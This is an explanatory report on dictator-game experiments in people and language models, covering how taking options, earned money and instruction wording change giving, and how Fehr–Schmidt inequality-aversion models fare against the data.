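# How the available options, the source of the money and the wording change dictator-game giving in people and language models

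## What is a dictator game, and what was giving in it taken to show?

A dictator game is an experiment in which one person, the dictator, decides alone how to divide some money with another, the recipient. The two are usually strangers who never learn each other's names, and they play only once. Either may start with some money, called an endowment. The dictator chooses how much money moves to the recipient (the transfer) from a fixed list of amounts (the choice set). Both then collect what they have, and the game ends.

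Economists have used the dictator game since the 1980s to measure how much people care about what others get. More recently, researchers have given the same choice to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The choices of both people and models depend a good deal on details that should matter little under the usual theories: which transfers are available, where the money came from and how the instructions are worded. This is a problem for what giving in the game originally seemed to prove.

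### From the ultimatum game to the dictator game

The dictator game grew out of the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth and two colleagues introduced in 1982. In that game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. If both players care only about money, the proposer should offer next to nothing. Real proposers offer much more, often half.

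A proposer may make a generous offer out of a wish to be fair or out of fear that a lower one would be rejected. The fear is reasonable. In *Fairness and the Assumptions of Economics*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) had students play for $10 and asked each for the lowest offer they would accept. The averages in three groups ranged from $2.00 to $2.59, so even a perfectly selfish proposer who guessed this would offer a few dollars.

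So in their next experiment they removed the veto. Each of 161 psychology students at Cornell University had $20 to divide with an anonymous classmate, who could not refuse. The only options were $10 each, or $18 for oneself and $2 for the classmate. Of the students, 122 (76%) chose the even split. They knew that the experimenters would draw eight pairs at random and pay them what they had chosen, so *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) is not quite right to call the choice hypothetical.

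A second stage suggested that the even split was more than a whim. Students could share $10 equally with somebody who had split evenly or $12 equally with somebody who had kept $18, so choosing the fair partner cost them a dollar. Of the students who had split evenly themselves, 88% chose the fair partner, compared with only 31% of those who had kept $18.

Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994), in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, then ran the ultimatum game and the dictator game side by side, with and without real pay. With real pay the two games came out significantly different, and the authors concluded that fairness by itself could not explain the behaviour they saw. Doubling the sum did not change this. But the dictators did not keep everything either. According to a survey by Engelmann and Strobel (2007), *Preferences over Income Distributions*, dictators in these early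 games gave about 20% on average, with about a fifth of them giving half and about a third giving nothing. (Accounts differ a little. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, put the share who gave nothing in the Forsythe experiment at only about 20%, with another 60% somewhere between nothing and half.)

A fifth choosing the even split is far below the 76% found in 1986. Engelmann and Strobel think the 1986 figure was so high because the only alternative was so lopsided. That seems right, since someone whose favourite division of $20 is $13 to $7 may well prefer $10 each to $18 and $2, and would then count as an equal splitter in a two-option experiment. How generous people look therefore depends a lot on the options they are given.

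More than a hundred dictator experiments followed. Engel (2011), in *Dictator Games*, combined their results statistically in a meta-study and found that people gave away about 28% of the pot on average. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) uses this average as the human benchmark when it gives the game to language models. Zhang and Ortmann (2014), whose reanalysis is listed in FORRT's catalogue of replications, *Dictator games*, found the meta-study robust except in how it coded experiments where the dictator may also take money. That exception is relevant to the rest of this report.

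### Why giving looked like a taste for fairness

These results were taken to show that dictators who give place some value on what the recipient ends up with, because they have no strategic reason to give. The recipient cannot reject the division, cannot pay the dictator back and does not know who the dictator is, and the two will not play again.

Giving can be rational and is consistent with economic theory as such, because the standard axioms leave open what a person cares about. *Moral Costs and Rational Choice* (Cox, List and colleagues, 2019) points out that a theory of how someone trades off hot dogs against hamburgers works equally well for how they trade off their own hamburgers against someone else's. The dictator game refutes the extra assumption, which economists had usually made without much comment, that people want things only for themselves.

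If giving reveals a preference, one can try to model that preference. Around 2000, several economists proposed models in which preferences depend only on the final payoffs, meaning what each person ends up with. These are called distributional preference models, and the best known is Fehr and Schmidt's.

### The Fehr–Schmidt formula

Fehr and Schmidt assume that some people dislike inequality between themselves and others. They dislike being behind, and they also dislike being ahead, though no more than being behind. Let x be the person's own payoff and y the other's. The value the person puts on an outcome is then

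U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

A person's utility is their own money, minus α (alpha) times how far they are behind the other person, minus β (beta) times how far they are ahead. Only one of the two penalties can apply at a time. Each person has their own α and β, and a purely selfish person has zero for both. Fehr and Schmidt require β to be no larger than α and to lie between 0 and 1. A person with a β of 1 would be willing to throw away a dollar just to be less far ahead, which Fehr and Schmidt find very implausible.

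When a dictator who has more money than the recipient gives away one dollar, the gap between them shrinks by two dollars, because one loses a dollar and the other gains it. If β is the value in dollars that the dictator places on shrinking the gap by one dollar, this reduction is worth 2β. The dictator therefore prefers to give if 2β is more than the dollar given up, which happens when β is above 1/2. At exactly 1/2, the dictator is indifferent.

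### A worked prediction

A set-up that List used illustrates the formula. The dictator starts with $10 and the recipient with $5. In the ordinary version, the dictator may transfer $0 to $5 in steps of 50 cents. In another version, the dictator may also take up to $5. These taking options are negative transfers, so the choice set runs from −$5 to $5.

If the transfer is t, the dictator ends with 10 − t and the recipient with 5 + t. The dictator is ahead by 5 − 2t as long as t is below $2.50, and in that range

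U = (10 − t) − β(5 − 2t) = 10 − 5β + (2β − 1)t

So value rises with t if β is above 1/2 and falls if β is below 1/2. Past $2.50 the dictator has less than the recipient, and each further dollar lowers the value both as lost money and through α, so no dictator in this model gives more than $2.50. The table gives the value of four transfers for two dictators, one with β = 0.6 and one with β = 0.3. Both have α = 1, which affects only the last row.

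| Transfer | Dictator ends with | Recipient ends with | Value if β = 0.6 | Value if β = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −$5 | $15 | $0 | 6.0 | 10.5 |
| $0 | $10 | $5 | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| $2.50 | $7.50 | $7.50 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| $5 | $5 | $10 | 0 | 0 |

The dictator with β = 0.6 gives $2.50. Adding the −$5 option doesn't change this, because that option is even worse for this person than keeping the $10. The dictator with β = 0.3 gives nothing in the ordinary version and takes the full $5 when taking is allowed. In both versions, the people who give are those with β above 1/2, so the share of givers should be the same.

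Fehr and Schmidt's theory does predict that the *average* transfer will fall once taking is possible, though. If half of the dictators are of each type, it drops from $1.25 to −$1.25. A smaller share of givers is therefore evidence against the theory, but a lower average is not.

The formula predicts that dictators will either equalise or keep as much as they can (unless β is exactly 1/2), but most of the dictators in the Forsythe experiment gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that the data refute this prediction. They suggest replacing the linear penalty with one in which each extra dollar of advantage bothers people more than the one before. Suppose the penalty for being ahead is one-twelfth of the gap squared. Keeping the $10 leaves a gap of $5 and is worth 10 − 25/12, or about 7.9. Giving $1 leaves a gap of $3 and is worth 9 − 9/12, or 8.25, and giving $2 is worth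 about 7.9 again, so this dictator gives $1. Taking $5 would open a gap of $15 and be worth −3.75, so the dictator still gives $1 when taking is possible. The revised formula therefore allows for intermediate gifts without changing the prediction about taking options.

### What the prediction really depends on

The prediction depends little on the details of the formula. It requires that people have fixed preferences over final payoffs and that these preferences are single-peaked, meaning that as the transfer goes up, its value to the dictator rises to one best point and then falls.

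Anyone who gives a positive amount when they could have given nothing prefers that gift to zero, so the peak of their preferences lies above zero. Below the peak, they like a transfer less the smaller it is, so every taking option is worse for them than giving nothing. Adding taking options therefore cannot turn a giver into a non-giver. It can only change the choices of people who gave nothing, some of whom may have chosen zero because no lower option was available.

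Cox and colleagues separate the assumption that preferences have a single peak from a weaker requirement, consistency of choice. Consistency means that if a person picks an option from a long list, they also pick it from any shorter list that still contains it. Suppose a dictator starts with $10 and the other player with $5. The dictator would most like to have $15 and leave the other player $0, would next prefer $7.50 each, and likes the starting split least. This ranking has two peaks and looks strange, but it is consistent. The dictator gives $2.50 in the ordinary game and takes $5 when taking is allowed. So if preferences can have more than one peak, a person who chooses consistently may give in the ordinary game and still take when they can.

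A consistent dictator cannot switch from one old option to another when the list gets longer. Somebody who gave $2.50 cannot start giving $1, or nothing, because −$5 has been added. If the share of givers falls in an experiment with taking options, that counts against single-peaked preferences, and therefore against Fehr and Schmidt's model. If an old option, such as a transfer of zero, becomes *more* popular on the longer list, that counts against all fixed preferences over final payoffs, whether or not they are single-peaked.

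The prediction about givers does fail. List found far fewer givers once taking was possible, and in a recent replication by Abraham and Krčál (2026), *Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out*, the share of givers fell from 64% to 42% (p = 0.057).

### Options, origins and words

Letting the dictator take money is one of three ways experimenters have altered the game. The three are easy to confuse, partly because one experiment may use more than one of them.

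Adding options changes which final payoffs the dictator can bring about. Distributional preference models permit some reaction to this, within the limits just described.

Changing the source of the money doesn't change the possible payoffs. The dictator again holds $10 and the recipient $5, but they earned the money by doing a task instead of getting it from the experimenter as a windfall. The formula depends only on final payoffs, so dictators should do what they did before. List's experiment with earned money should be compared with his game that allows taking up to $5, because the two have the same choice set. Comparing it with the ordinary give-only game would mix the effect of earning the money with the effect of being allowed to take.

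Fehr and Schmidt's formula measures inequality from an equal split. They justify this by the conditions of the laboratory, where people come in as equals, know nothing about each other and get their roles by chance. This justification is weaker when one person has earned more than the other, so a defender of the formula could reasonably argue that the reference point may need to move. But the formula does not specify where it should move.

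The most demanding test changes only the wording. In one version, the dictator holds $15, the recipient holds nothing, and the dictator may give up to $10. In the other, the dictator holds $5, the recipient holds $10, and the dictator may take up to $10. Both versions allow the same final outcomes, ranging from $15 for the dictator and $0 for the recipient to $5 for the dictator and $10 for the recipient. The second version is called a take frame. It differs from a taking option, which adds new outcomes to the choice set. Some wording changes are smaller, such as giving the game a new name.

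Fehr and Schmidt mention evidence that people cooperate more in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players can help the other at a cost, when the experimenter calls it a "community game" rather than a "Wall Street game". They suggest that the friendlier name makes players more optimistic about what the other will do. That may well be right, but the other player in a dictator game does nothing, so any effect of wording on what dictators give needs a different explanation.

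### How a language model plays

A language model takes and produces text, so the experimenter describes the game in writing and reads the division from the reply. The experimenter normally splits the description between a system prompt, which gives standing instructions about who the model is supposed to be or how it should behave, and a user prompt, which describes the task.

In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), the system prompt describes the model as a decision maker paired with another player. The user prompt asks it to divide $100 and reply with a single whole number, the amount for the other player. *BehaviorBench* (2026) also uses $100, but its system prompt describes the model as a player in "an economics game". In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026), the system prompt reads only "Standard allocation experiment."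 The user prompt says that the model *has* an endowment and may transfer any part of it to another anonymous participant. Some versions ask for only the number, and others tell the model to reason step by step first.

These are all meant to be the same plain dictator game, but "divide $100" suggests a common pot, and "you have an endowment" suggests that the money already belongs to the dictator. Researchers should test whether such differences matter rather than assume that they don't.

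Einwiller and colleagues designed their study around this worry. They wrote ten versions of the instructions by hand, all intended to be neutral, and gave each version ten times to each of eight models, which makes up to 100 answers per model under each condition. By default the sum was $10 and the system prompt was "You are a helpful assistant." Repetition is useful because a model's answer to the same prompt can vary. They left temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words, at 1.0, the default of the service they used. A model's 100 answers are not equivalent to answers from 100 participants, because their spread reflects chance and wording within one system, whereas the spread in a human experiment also includes differences between people.

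The models answered in their own words, often with reasons, and each model then converted its own answers into numerical amounts kept and given. Einwiller and colleagues discarded refusals and unusable replies.

Language models also play without real money. Pay was essential to the human experiments because a gift that costs the giver nothing is weak evidence of generosity, and Forsythe and colleagues found that ultimatum game results did not replicate when the players were not paid. A model that "keeps" $60 of $100 has only written down a number. One can still use that number as x in Fehr and Schmidt's formula to calculate a β, but what the β would measure is much less clear than it was with the Cornell students.

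## What happens to giving when taking is allowed?

List ran the best-known test of whether people still give when they could take instead, with students at the University of Maryland in 2005. Dictators sat in one room and recipients in another. One group of dictators played the ordinary game from the worked example, in which the dictator has $10, the recipient has $5 and the dictator can give up to $5. A second group had the same options but could also take $1 from the recipient. A third group could take up to $5. Each dictator played only one version.

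Dictators in a fourth group could also take up to $5, but they and the recipients first spent half an hour earning their money by sorting and handling fund-raising letters for a charity. Dictators earned $10 and recipients $5.

| Version | Dictators | Gave something | Median transfer | Mean transfer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Give only | 24 | 71% | $1.00 | $1.33 |
| Could also take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.00 | $0.33 |
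| Could also take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$4.50 | −$2.48 |
| Could also take up to $5, money earned | 47 | 6% | $0.00 | −$1.00 |

Adding the option to take $1 halved the share of dictators who gave, and letting them take any amount up to $5 left only five givers out of 50. Both drops were statistically significant. Those who still gave were about as generous as before. Their average gift was roughly $1.90 in the ordinary game, $1.55 when they could take $1 and $2.10 when they could take up to $5.

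When the money was earned, 3 of the 47 dictators gave, 13 took, and the other 31 (66%) did neither. Giving was about as rare as in the windfall version with the same options, but taking was much less common.

Only 24 dictators played the ordinary game, and 17 of them gave. With so few dictators, the true share of givers could plausibly be between about 50% and 85%, so the experiment is better evidence that giving falls than of how far it falls.

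### Bardsley's experiments

Nicholas Bardsley ran a similar experiment before List, who learned of it while his own paper was under review. *Dictator game giving* (Bardsley, 2008) reports the results. In the version closest to List's, dictators could give up to seven units of money or take up to two.

Bardsley concluded that allowing people to take can reverse their generosity. This is a stronger result than a fall in the number of givers, because a giver who is nearly indifferent between a small gift and nothing might switch to nothing by accident. A giver who reverses goes past zero and takes the other person's money, which nobody with single-peaked preferences over final payoffs would do.

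### Does a taking option tell dictators that the money is theirs?

One possible explanation is that dictators are unsure whose money it is. The experimenter handed it out for no reason, so a dictator may look for hints about who has a right to it. If the instructions permit taking the recipient's share, she may conclude that the whole sum is hers. She might therefore give in one game and take in the other while consistently believing that everybody should get what they are entitled to.

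Cappelen, Nielsen and colleagues (2012), in *Give and Take in Dictator Games*, tested this with 430 dictators, far more than List had. The dictators were Danish adults aged 21 to 84 who took part online after the national statistics office invited them by letter. Neither the other participants nor the experimenters could find out who had chosen what.

Two of the four versions copied List's ordinary game and his $5 taking game. The dictator held 200 kroner and the recipient 100, about $50 in total. In the ordinary game the dictator could give up to 100 kroner, and in the taking game the dictator could also take up to 100. 73.9% of dictators gave something in the ordinary game and 33.9% did in the taking game.

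In the other two versions, people first had to count orange cells in a grid. Anyone who got 12 grids right within five minutes earned 150 kroner, and anyone who didn't earned nothing and dropped out of this part. The computer then paired people who had passed and picked one of each pair at random to divide the 300 kroner. Both had done the same work for the same pay, so there was little doubt about who was entitled to what. If taking options affect giving because people infer from them who owns the money, the effect should be much smaller here.

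Taking options mattered about as much as in the windfall versions. They lowered the share of givers from 70.8% to 35.6%, a fall of 35 percentage points, compared with 40 in the windfall versions.

In the versions with earned money, each person had earned 150 kroner, but the instructions then provisionally allotted 200 to the dictator and 100 to the recipient. A dictator who transferred nothing therefore kept 50 kroner that the recipient had earned. When taking was possible, 64% of the dictators kept at least that much of the recipient's earnings.

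Cappelen and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about entitlement cannot explain the effect. It clearly can't explain all of it. But the difference between the two falls is only an estimate, and the margin of error around it is wide enough that clear entitlements might have shrunk the effect by up to about 23 points, or by more than half. So doubts about ownership could still play some part. (The dictators in List's earnings version had been paid twice as much as the recipients for the same job, which leaves more room for disagreement about who deserves what. That version is therefore not a clean test of this idea.)

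The Danish experiment also shows that the fall in giving is not limited to students. It was large among men and women, younger and older people, and the more and less educated, with no significant differences between these groups.

### Outside Europe and the United States

The effect was smaller in Botswana than in Maryland. *Dictator giving and taking* (Drouvelis, 2023) repeated List's three windfall games with 165 dictators at the University of Botswana, using the same instructions in English. Each player got 10 pula, a little under a dollar, and the dictator got another 10 to divide. In the ordinary game, 92% of dictators gave something. This fell to 64% when they could also take 1 pula, and the share was the same when they could take up to 10.

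Giving fell significantly in Botswana too, but most people still gave, and the most common gift was still half of the extra 10 pula. Even with the full range of taking options, the average transfer stayed positive (1.34 pula), whereas in Maryland it was well below zero. Drouvelis suggests that this may have to do with *botho*, a Tswana ideal of treating the wider community like an extended family, but did not test the idea.

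The recent Czech replication by Abraham and Krčál is smaller, with 71 dictators in the two versions that resemble List's. They also ran two versions in which the recipient first chose whether to enter the game. In these, the share of givers was 50% without taking options and 43% with them, which is not a significant difference. A direct test of whether the fall was smaller in these versions than in the first two was also not significant, so the results only suggest that people are more consistent when the recipient has agreed to take part.

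### Were the takers there all along?

A natural objection is that the ordinary game hides people who would like to take. A dictator who transfers nothing may be content with the starting split, or may want to take money but lack the option. When taking is allowed, those who wanted to take will do so. They were never generous, so the new option reveals their preference without making anyone less generous.

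This is a good explanation of why taking appears, and it can explain a fall in the average transfer. The Czech results fit it quite well in one respect, because similar shares of people chose the most selfish option in both versions. In the ordinary game, 36% gave nothing. In the taking version, 32% took the most they could, which was 75 of the recipient's 125 tokens. The two groups may well be the same kind of people.

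But hidden takers already give nothing in the ordinary game, so letting them take cannot reduce the number of people who give. If 29% of people give nothing in the ordinary game and hidden takers explain the whole change, then 29% should give nothing or take when taking is allowed. The table compares these shares. Because the experimenters assigned people to versions or the versions drew on similar people, the gap between the two shares estimates the minimum share of people who would give in the first game but not in the second.

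| Experiment | Did not give in the ordinary game | Did not give when they could take | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List, could take $1 | 29% | 65% | 36 |
| List, could take up to $5 | 29% | 90% | 61 |
| Cappelen and colleagues, windfall | 26% | 66% | 40 |
| Cappelen and colleagues, earned | 29% | 64% | 35 |
| Drouvelis, could take 1 pula | 8% | 36% | 28 |
| Drouvelis, could take up to 10 pula | 8% | 36% | 28 |
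| Abraham and Krčál | 36% | 58% | 22 |

The gap is positive every time. In the Danish windfall games, it is more than half of the people who would have given. Some rows are uncertain, but hidden takers are unlikely to have produced this pattern.

Preferences over final payoffs can still be treated as fixed if they are allowed to have more than one peak. The dictator described earlier, who gives $2.50 in the ordinary game and takes $5 when that is allowed, is an example. This would explain even the reversal that Bardsley reported, but not a giver who neither gives nor takes once taking is allowed.

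So it matters whether the former givers ended up taking or doing nothing. Cox and colleagues checked this in List's data by comparing the ordinary game with the one that allowed taking $1. Only one of the original options, a gift of $1.50, became more popular when taking was allowed, and two people accounted for the increase. They think List's results refute single-peaked preferences but are mostly compatible with consistent choice, and they say the same of Bardsley's second experiment.

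The published figures for this version don't agree. The 16 givers gave about $25 between them. If the mean transfer over all 46 dictators was $0.33, as in List's table, then about 10 people must have taken the dollar and 20 chosen zero. That would make zero more popular than in the ordinary game (43% against 29%). But Drouvelis gives the mean of the same data as $0.09, which implies 21 takers and only 9 zeros. The second count fits what Cox and colleagues found, while the first fits List's remark that nearly twice as many people took $5 in the larger game as took $1 in the smaller one. Even if the first count is right, the rise in zeros would not be statistically significant, because the ordinary game had so few dictators.

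The Botswana experiment provides better evidence on this point. Only 4 of 53 dictators gave nothing in the ordinary game. When they could also take 1 pula, the share who neither gave nor took rose by nearly 20 percentage points, to about 14 of 53 (p = 0.02). The additional dictators could still have made any gift available in the ordinary game, so no fixed ranking of final payoffs can explain the change. But when dictators could take up to 10 pula, choosing zero was no more common than in the ordinary game, so I would not rest the whole case on this one comparison.

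### Most people still leave money behind

Many dictators who could have taken more did not, both in List's experiment and in the replications, so these results do not show that people are selfish once they have the chance. The median transfer in List's $5 game was −$4.50, so at most half of the dictators can have taken the full $5. In the Danish taking games the median was zero, so about half or more of the dictators took nothing from a stranger who would never know who they were.

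We can measure this restraint by how much more money the average dictator could have had. In List's ordinary game, this was $1.33, the average gift. In the $5 game, the average dictator took $2.48 of the $5 available, leaving $2.52. In Denmark, the amount rose from 29 kroner in the ordinary windfall game to 79 in the taking game. When taking was allowed, people were much less generous relative to the starting split, but they gave up more money relative to the most selfish choice they could have made.

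List suspected that with full anonymity and suitable wording, nearly everyone would take the full $5. The Danish results are evidence against the anonymity part of this prediction, since the experimenters there could not identify participants. The results don't show whether different wording would have led to more taking.

Distributional preference models easily explain why some dictators stop short of taking everything, but they have trouble explaining why others stop giving when taking is allowed. In one version of Fehr and Schmidt's formula, the penalty for being ahead grows with the square of the gap. If the penalty is one thirty-sixth of the gap squared, keeping the $10 in List's set-up leaves a gap of $5 and is worth 10 − 25/36, or about 9.3. Taking $2 opens a gap of $9 and is worth 12 − 81/36, or 9.75. Taking all $5 opens a gap of $15 and is worth only 8.75. This dictator gives nothing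 in the ordinary game and takes $2 in the taking game, and so is a hidden taker with some concern for the recipient.

### What the combined studies add

Engel's meta-study found that taking options had no significant effect on giving. *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments* (Zhang and Ortmann, 2014) used his data and statistical models and found that they reduce giving by an amount that is both significant and large enough to matter. This is the only important difference between the two papers' results.

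In a thesis that includes this work, however, Zhang reports that the effect disappears if one measures giving from a reference point other than the original endowment. List's figures illustrate how this can happen. On a scale from the most selfish option (0%) to the most generous (100%), the average dictator's choice barely changed. It was 27% in the ordinary game, 22% when taking $1 was possible and 25% when taking $5 was. But this doesn't reconcile the results with a distributional preference model, which is about dollars, not positions on a scale. If anything, the similar percentages may mean that some dictators choose a place on the list of options and pay less attention to the amount of money involved.

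A later reanalysis is less favourable to Zhang and Ortmann. In *Incentivization matters*, Grech, Nax and Soos checked the studies behind Engel's data and corrected many errors, such as standard deviations that he had entered as standard errors. In one of their regressions, which covers 445 experimental groups, a taking option lowers giving by 6.5% of the pot, but the effect is not statistically significant.

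These regressions compare experiments that also differ in other ways, such as the country, the sum and the kind of recipient, and statistical controls can only partly correct for that. They also record only whether taking was allowed, not how much, although List's results differed greatly depending on whether dictators could take $1 or $5. The experiments that change only the list of options are better evidence, and the share of givers fell in each of them when taking was allowed.

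## How does giving change when the money was earned?

In the ordinary dictator game, people get by luck the money and the power to divide it. Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991), in *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, suspected that this encourages sharing. People often draw lots to be fair, so participants may think the experimenter is treating them fairly and that they should do the same for each other.

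In a 1994 experiment, people competed for the dictator's role. Twelve participants at a time answered ten questions about current events. The six with the best scores became dictators, and the instructions said that they had "earned the right" to the role. They had earned only the role, because the $10 still came from the experimenter. The game was also presented as a sale, in which the dictator was a seller who named a price and the recipient was a buyer who had to pay it. A price of $9 left the buyer with $1.

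The quiz winners offered significantly less than dictators who got the role without a contest (p = 0.01). Only 4% offered $4 and nobody offered $5, although more than 20% still offered $3 or $4.

Some of this difference may have other causes. Hoffman and colleagues worried that telling people they have earned a right could suggest that the experimenter expects them to use it. The contest also changed who the dictators were, and people who do well in quizzes may be less generous to begin with.

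In another version, without a contest, nobody could find out what a dictator had done, not even the experimenter. Each dictator opened an envelope inside a large cardboard box, pocketed some of the ten $1 bills in it and replaced them with blank slips, so that all the envelopes felt the same. Two of every 14 envelopes had held only blank slips from the start, so an envelope without money didn't prove that a dictator had kept it all. Two-thirds of the 36 dictators gave nothing, and only four gave $3 or more.

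Full anonymity of this kind is called a double-blind procedure, and according to Engelmann and Strobel it reduces giving by about half. When an experiment combines it with earned money, much of the drop in giving can therefore come from the anonymity.

### Earning the money itself

The best-known experiment on earned money combined the two. In *Hardnose the Dictator*, Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom (2002) had dictators answer questions from the GMAT, the admissions test for business schools. Ogawa, Takemoto and colleagues (2009), in *Do haves count have-nots' work?*, report that there were 17 questions. High scorers received $40 and low scorers $10, and both could share the money with somebody else.

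With full anonymity, 92% of the dictators with $10 and 97% of those with $40 gave nothing, and nobody gave more than a fifth of the money. In earlier experiments, equally anonymous dictators with windfall money shared it in about 40% of cases. *Mental Accounting and Other-Regarding Behavior* (Cherry, 2001) compared windfall and earned money directly. The table shows how often its dictators made the self-interested choice.

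| Experiment | Windfall money | Earned money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cherry | 26% | 76% |
| Full anonymity (windfall figure from earlier experiments) | about 60% | about 95% |

The first row is the better comparison because both of its figures come from the same study. Earning the money raised the share of selfish choices by 50 percentage points in that row and by about 35 in the second, where there was less giving to reduce.

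Cherry and colleagues' claim that people behave rationally only when they bargain over "legitimate" assets is doubtful, because a person who likes to share a windfall is not making a mistake. But their results show that an experiment with windfall money can greatly overstate how much people would give a stranger out of their wages.

### When the recipient earned it

Dictators give much more when the recipient earned the money. In the working paper *Yours, Mine, and Ours* (2004), later published as *Mine and yours* (2008), Oxoby and Spraggon used a 20-question exam to set the sum to be divided. Up to eight correct answers produced $10, nine to 14 produced $20, and 15 or more produced $40. In one version the dictator took the exam, in another the recipient did, and in a third nobody did and the sum was random. When the recipient took it, the dictator had up to ten minutes to look through the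 questions and see how hard they were.

None of the dictators who had earned the money gave any away. The experiment had 168 pairs, which leaves 24 for this version, so the true share of givers may not be zero. If one in ten such dictators were willing to give, a group of 24 would still contain no givers about 8% of the time.

The other two versions look like this:

| Sum | Who earned it | Dictators | Average share for the recipient | Gave nothing | Gave more than half |
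| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 | Nobody | 20 | 24% | 35% | 0% |
| $10 | Recipient | 16 | 28% | 38% | 13% |
| $20 | Nobody | 23 | 20% | 26% | 0% |
| $20 | Recipient | 35 | 46% | 3% | 31% |
| $40 | Nobody | 18 | 20% | 11% | 0% |
| $40 | Recipient | 32 | 64% | 0% | 63% |

When the recipient had earned $40, most dictators gave away more than half, and the most common choice was to leave the recipient $30. Fehr and Schmidt's formula cannot produce this choice. A dictator who keeps $10 has $20 less than the recipient, so the outcome is worth 10 − 20α to her, while an even split is worth 20. Since α cannot be negative, she should always prefer the even split.

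The $10 rows are nearly the same. A recipient who guessed every answer would get about four right, which was enough to produce $10. This sum was therefore no sign of effort, and dictators treated these recipients much like people who had done nothing.

The experimenters never used the word "earned" in the instructions, though they said the recipient "generated" the money. Their result is therefore less open than Hoffman's to the objection that the instructions told people what to do.

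Oxoby and Spraggon explain the large transfers mainly as reciprocity, with dictators repaying the trust that recipients showed by working on the exam even though the dictator could keep everything. But dictators may simply have thought the money belonged to the person who had worked for it. Oxoby and Spraggon also describe an experiment by Bradley Ruffle (1998), in which recipients who scored in the top half of a quiz earned $10 for the dictator to divide and the rest earned $4. Dictators gave the better recipients 45% on average and the others 23%, compared with 34% when the sum was set at random. So a good result raised the recipient's share, and a poor one seems to have lowered it.

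### Gifts to charity

The evidence is more mixed when the recipient is a charity. *The Bonus-Income Donation Norm* (Drouvelis, Isen and Marx, 2019) discusses a Chinese experiment in which people gave less to an anti-poverty charity if they had to complete a long survey to get the money. This happened both in a laboratory and at a campus supermarket, where the experimenters presented the windfall as part of a thank-you campaign for customers. But the amounts people gave differed significantly between the two places, even though the experimenters had tried to keep everything else the same.

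Harrison and El Mouden (2011), in *Exploring the Effects of Working for Endowments on Behaviour in Standard Economic Games*, found no effect of working for the money on how much people gave. They gave 90 people at Oxford between £2 and £10 and let them donate some of it to Oxfam. A third got the money without doing any work, a third had to put pipette tips into boxes, and a third had to hold a squatting position. The share they donated was about the same in all three groups (p = 0.98).

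These tasks may not have made people feel entitled to the money. Of the 60 people who worked, only 36 said that they had earned it, and only 24 (40%) felt that they owned it, compared with 33% of those who had done nothing. Groups of 30 may also be too small to reveal a moderate effect.

Drouvelis and colleagues varied the amounts of both earned and windfall money. Their 217 participants at the University of Birmingham earned 25 pence for each correct answer in maths and word puzzles. The experimenters randomly assigned each person one of the two types for the last and longest task. Since people differ in which type they are better at, some earned more by chance. Participants then chose how much to donate to a local children's hospice. Afterwards they received an unexpected bonus of either £1 or £3 and could donate from that as well.

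People who had earned more gave hardly any more. The results rule out a 10% rise in earnings increasing donations by 5% or more, whereas a 10% rise in the bonus increased them by an estimated 15% or more. Each estimate is fairly trustworthy on its own because the amounts were random. Comparing them is harder because everyone decided how much to give from their earnings first and from the bonus second.

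In a second experiment, other participants judged how morally appropriate most people would find various donations. Each answer that matched the most common one gave them a chance to win a gift card. They rated a gift as at least somewhat appropriate if somebody with a £1 bonus gave 50 pence, or somebody with a £3 bonus gave £1. The standards for somebody who had earned £13 were close to those for the £3 bonus. People therefore seem to share the view that they have more of a duty to give from a windfall than from wages.

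Earning the money has a weaker effect on donations to charity than on giving in the usual dictator game, perhaps also because a charity's claim to the money is based on need. When two students play in a laboratory, the one who did the work may seem entitled to the money, but a sick child needs help no matter who earned it. None of these experiments tests this explanation directly.

### Shallow generosity or a rule about desert?

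The disappearance of giving could mean that people were never very generous. They may share a windfall because they hardly mind losing it, and stop sharing once the money feels like their own. If so, the windfall experiments mainly measured how people treat free money.

Another possibility is that people consistently follow the rule that those who earn money may keep it. When nobody has earned the money, neither person has a better claim and sharing seems fair. When the dictator has earned all of it, she may keep it all under the same rule. Oxoby and Spraggon cite experiments by James Konow (2000) that support a similar theory, in which a fair share depends on what each person put in.

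Both explanations predict the finding that dictators give nothing from their own earnings, so the cases in which the *recipient* earned the money are more useful for choosing between them. That money is still a windfall to the dictator. If people are merely careless with free money, they should give away about as much of it as of any other windfall. But they gave 64% of it, compared with 20% of the $40 windfalls.

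The experiments with taking options also support the rule, since earning the money did not make people more selfish in general. List's dictators took much less often when the money was earned. The Danish dictators, who held some of the recipient's earnings, gave almost as often as they did with windfall money.

Dictators did keep some of what recipients had earned, so they were not just following the rule. But a fixed rule combined with a fixed amount of self-interest can produce the whole pattern in the $40 games. Suppose a dictator likes money but feels worse the further she goes above the share f that she considers fair. If she keeps x dollars, the outcome is worth

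x − (x − f)²/20

The dictator's best choice is to keep $10 more than her fair share, if there is that much to keep. With a $40 windfall, her fair share is $20. Keeping $30 is worth 30 − 100/20 = 25, while keeping either $20 or the full $40 is worth 20, so she gives $10. If the recipient earned the $40, the dictator's fair share is zero, so she keeps $10 and gives $30. If the dictator earned it, her fair share is the full $40 and she gives nothing.

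The median transfers in Oxoby and Spraggon's experiment were $7.50, $30 and zero, which are close to 25%, 75% and nothing. A person can therefore give any of these shares without changing what she values.

The theory fits the $20 results less well. On average, dictators kept about $16 of a $20 windfall, which is $6 more than half, but they also kept $10.80 of the $20 that a recipient had earned. To explain this, we would have to assume that dictators thought a middling exam score gave the recipient a claim to only part of the money. That is plausible, but if we can adjust the fair share after seeing the results, the theory can fit almost any result.

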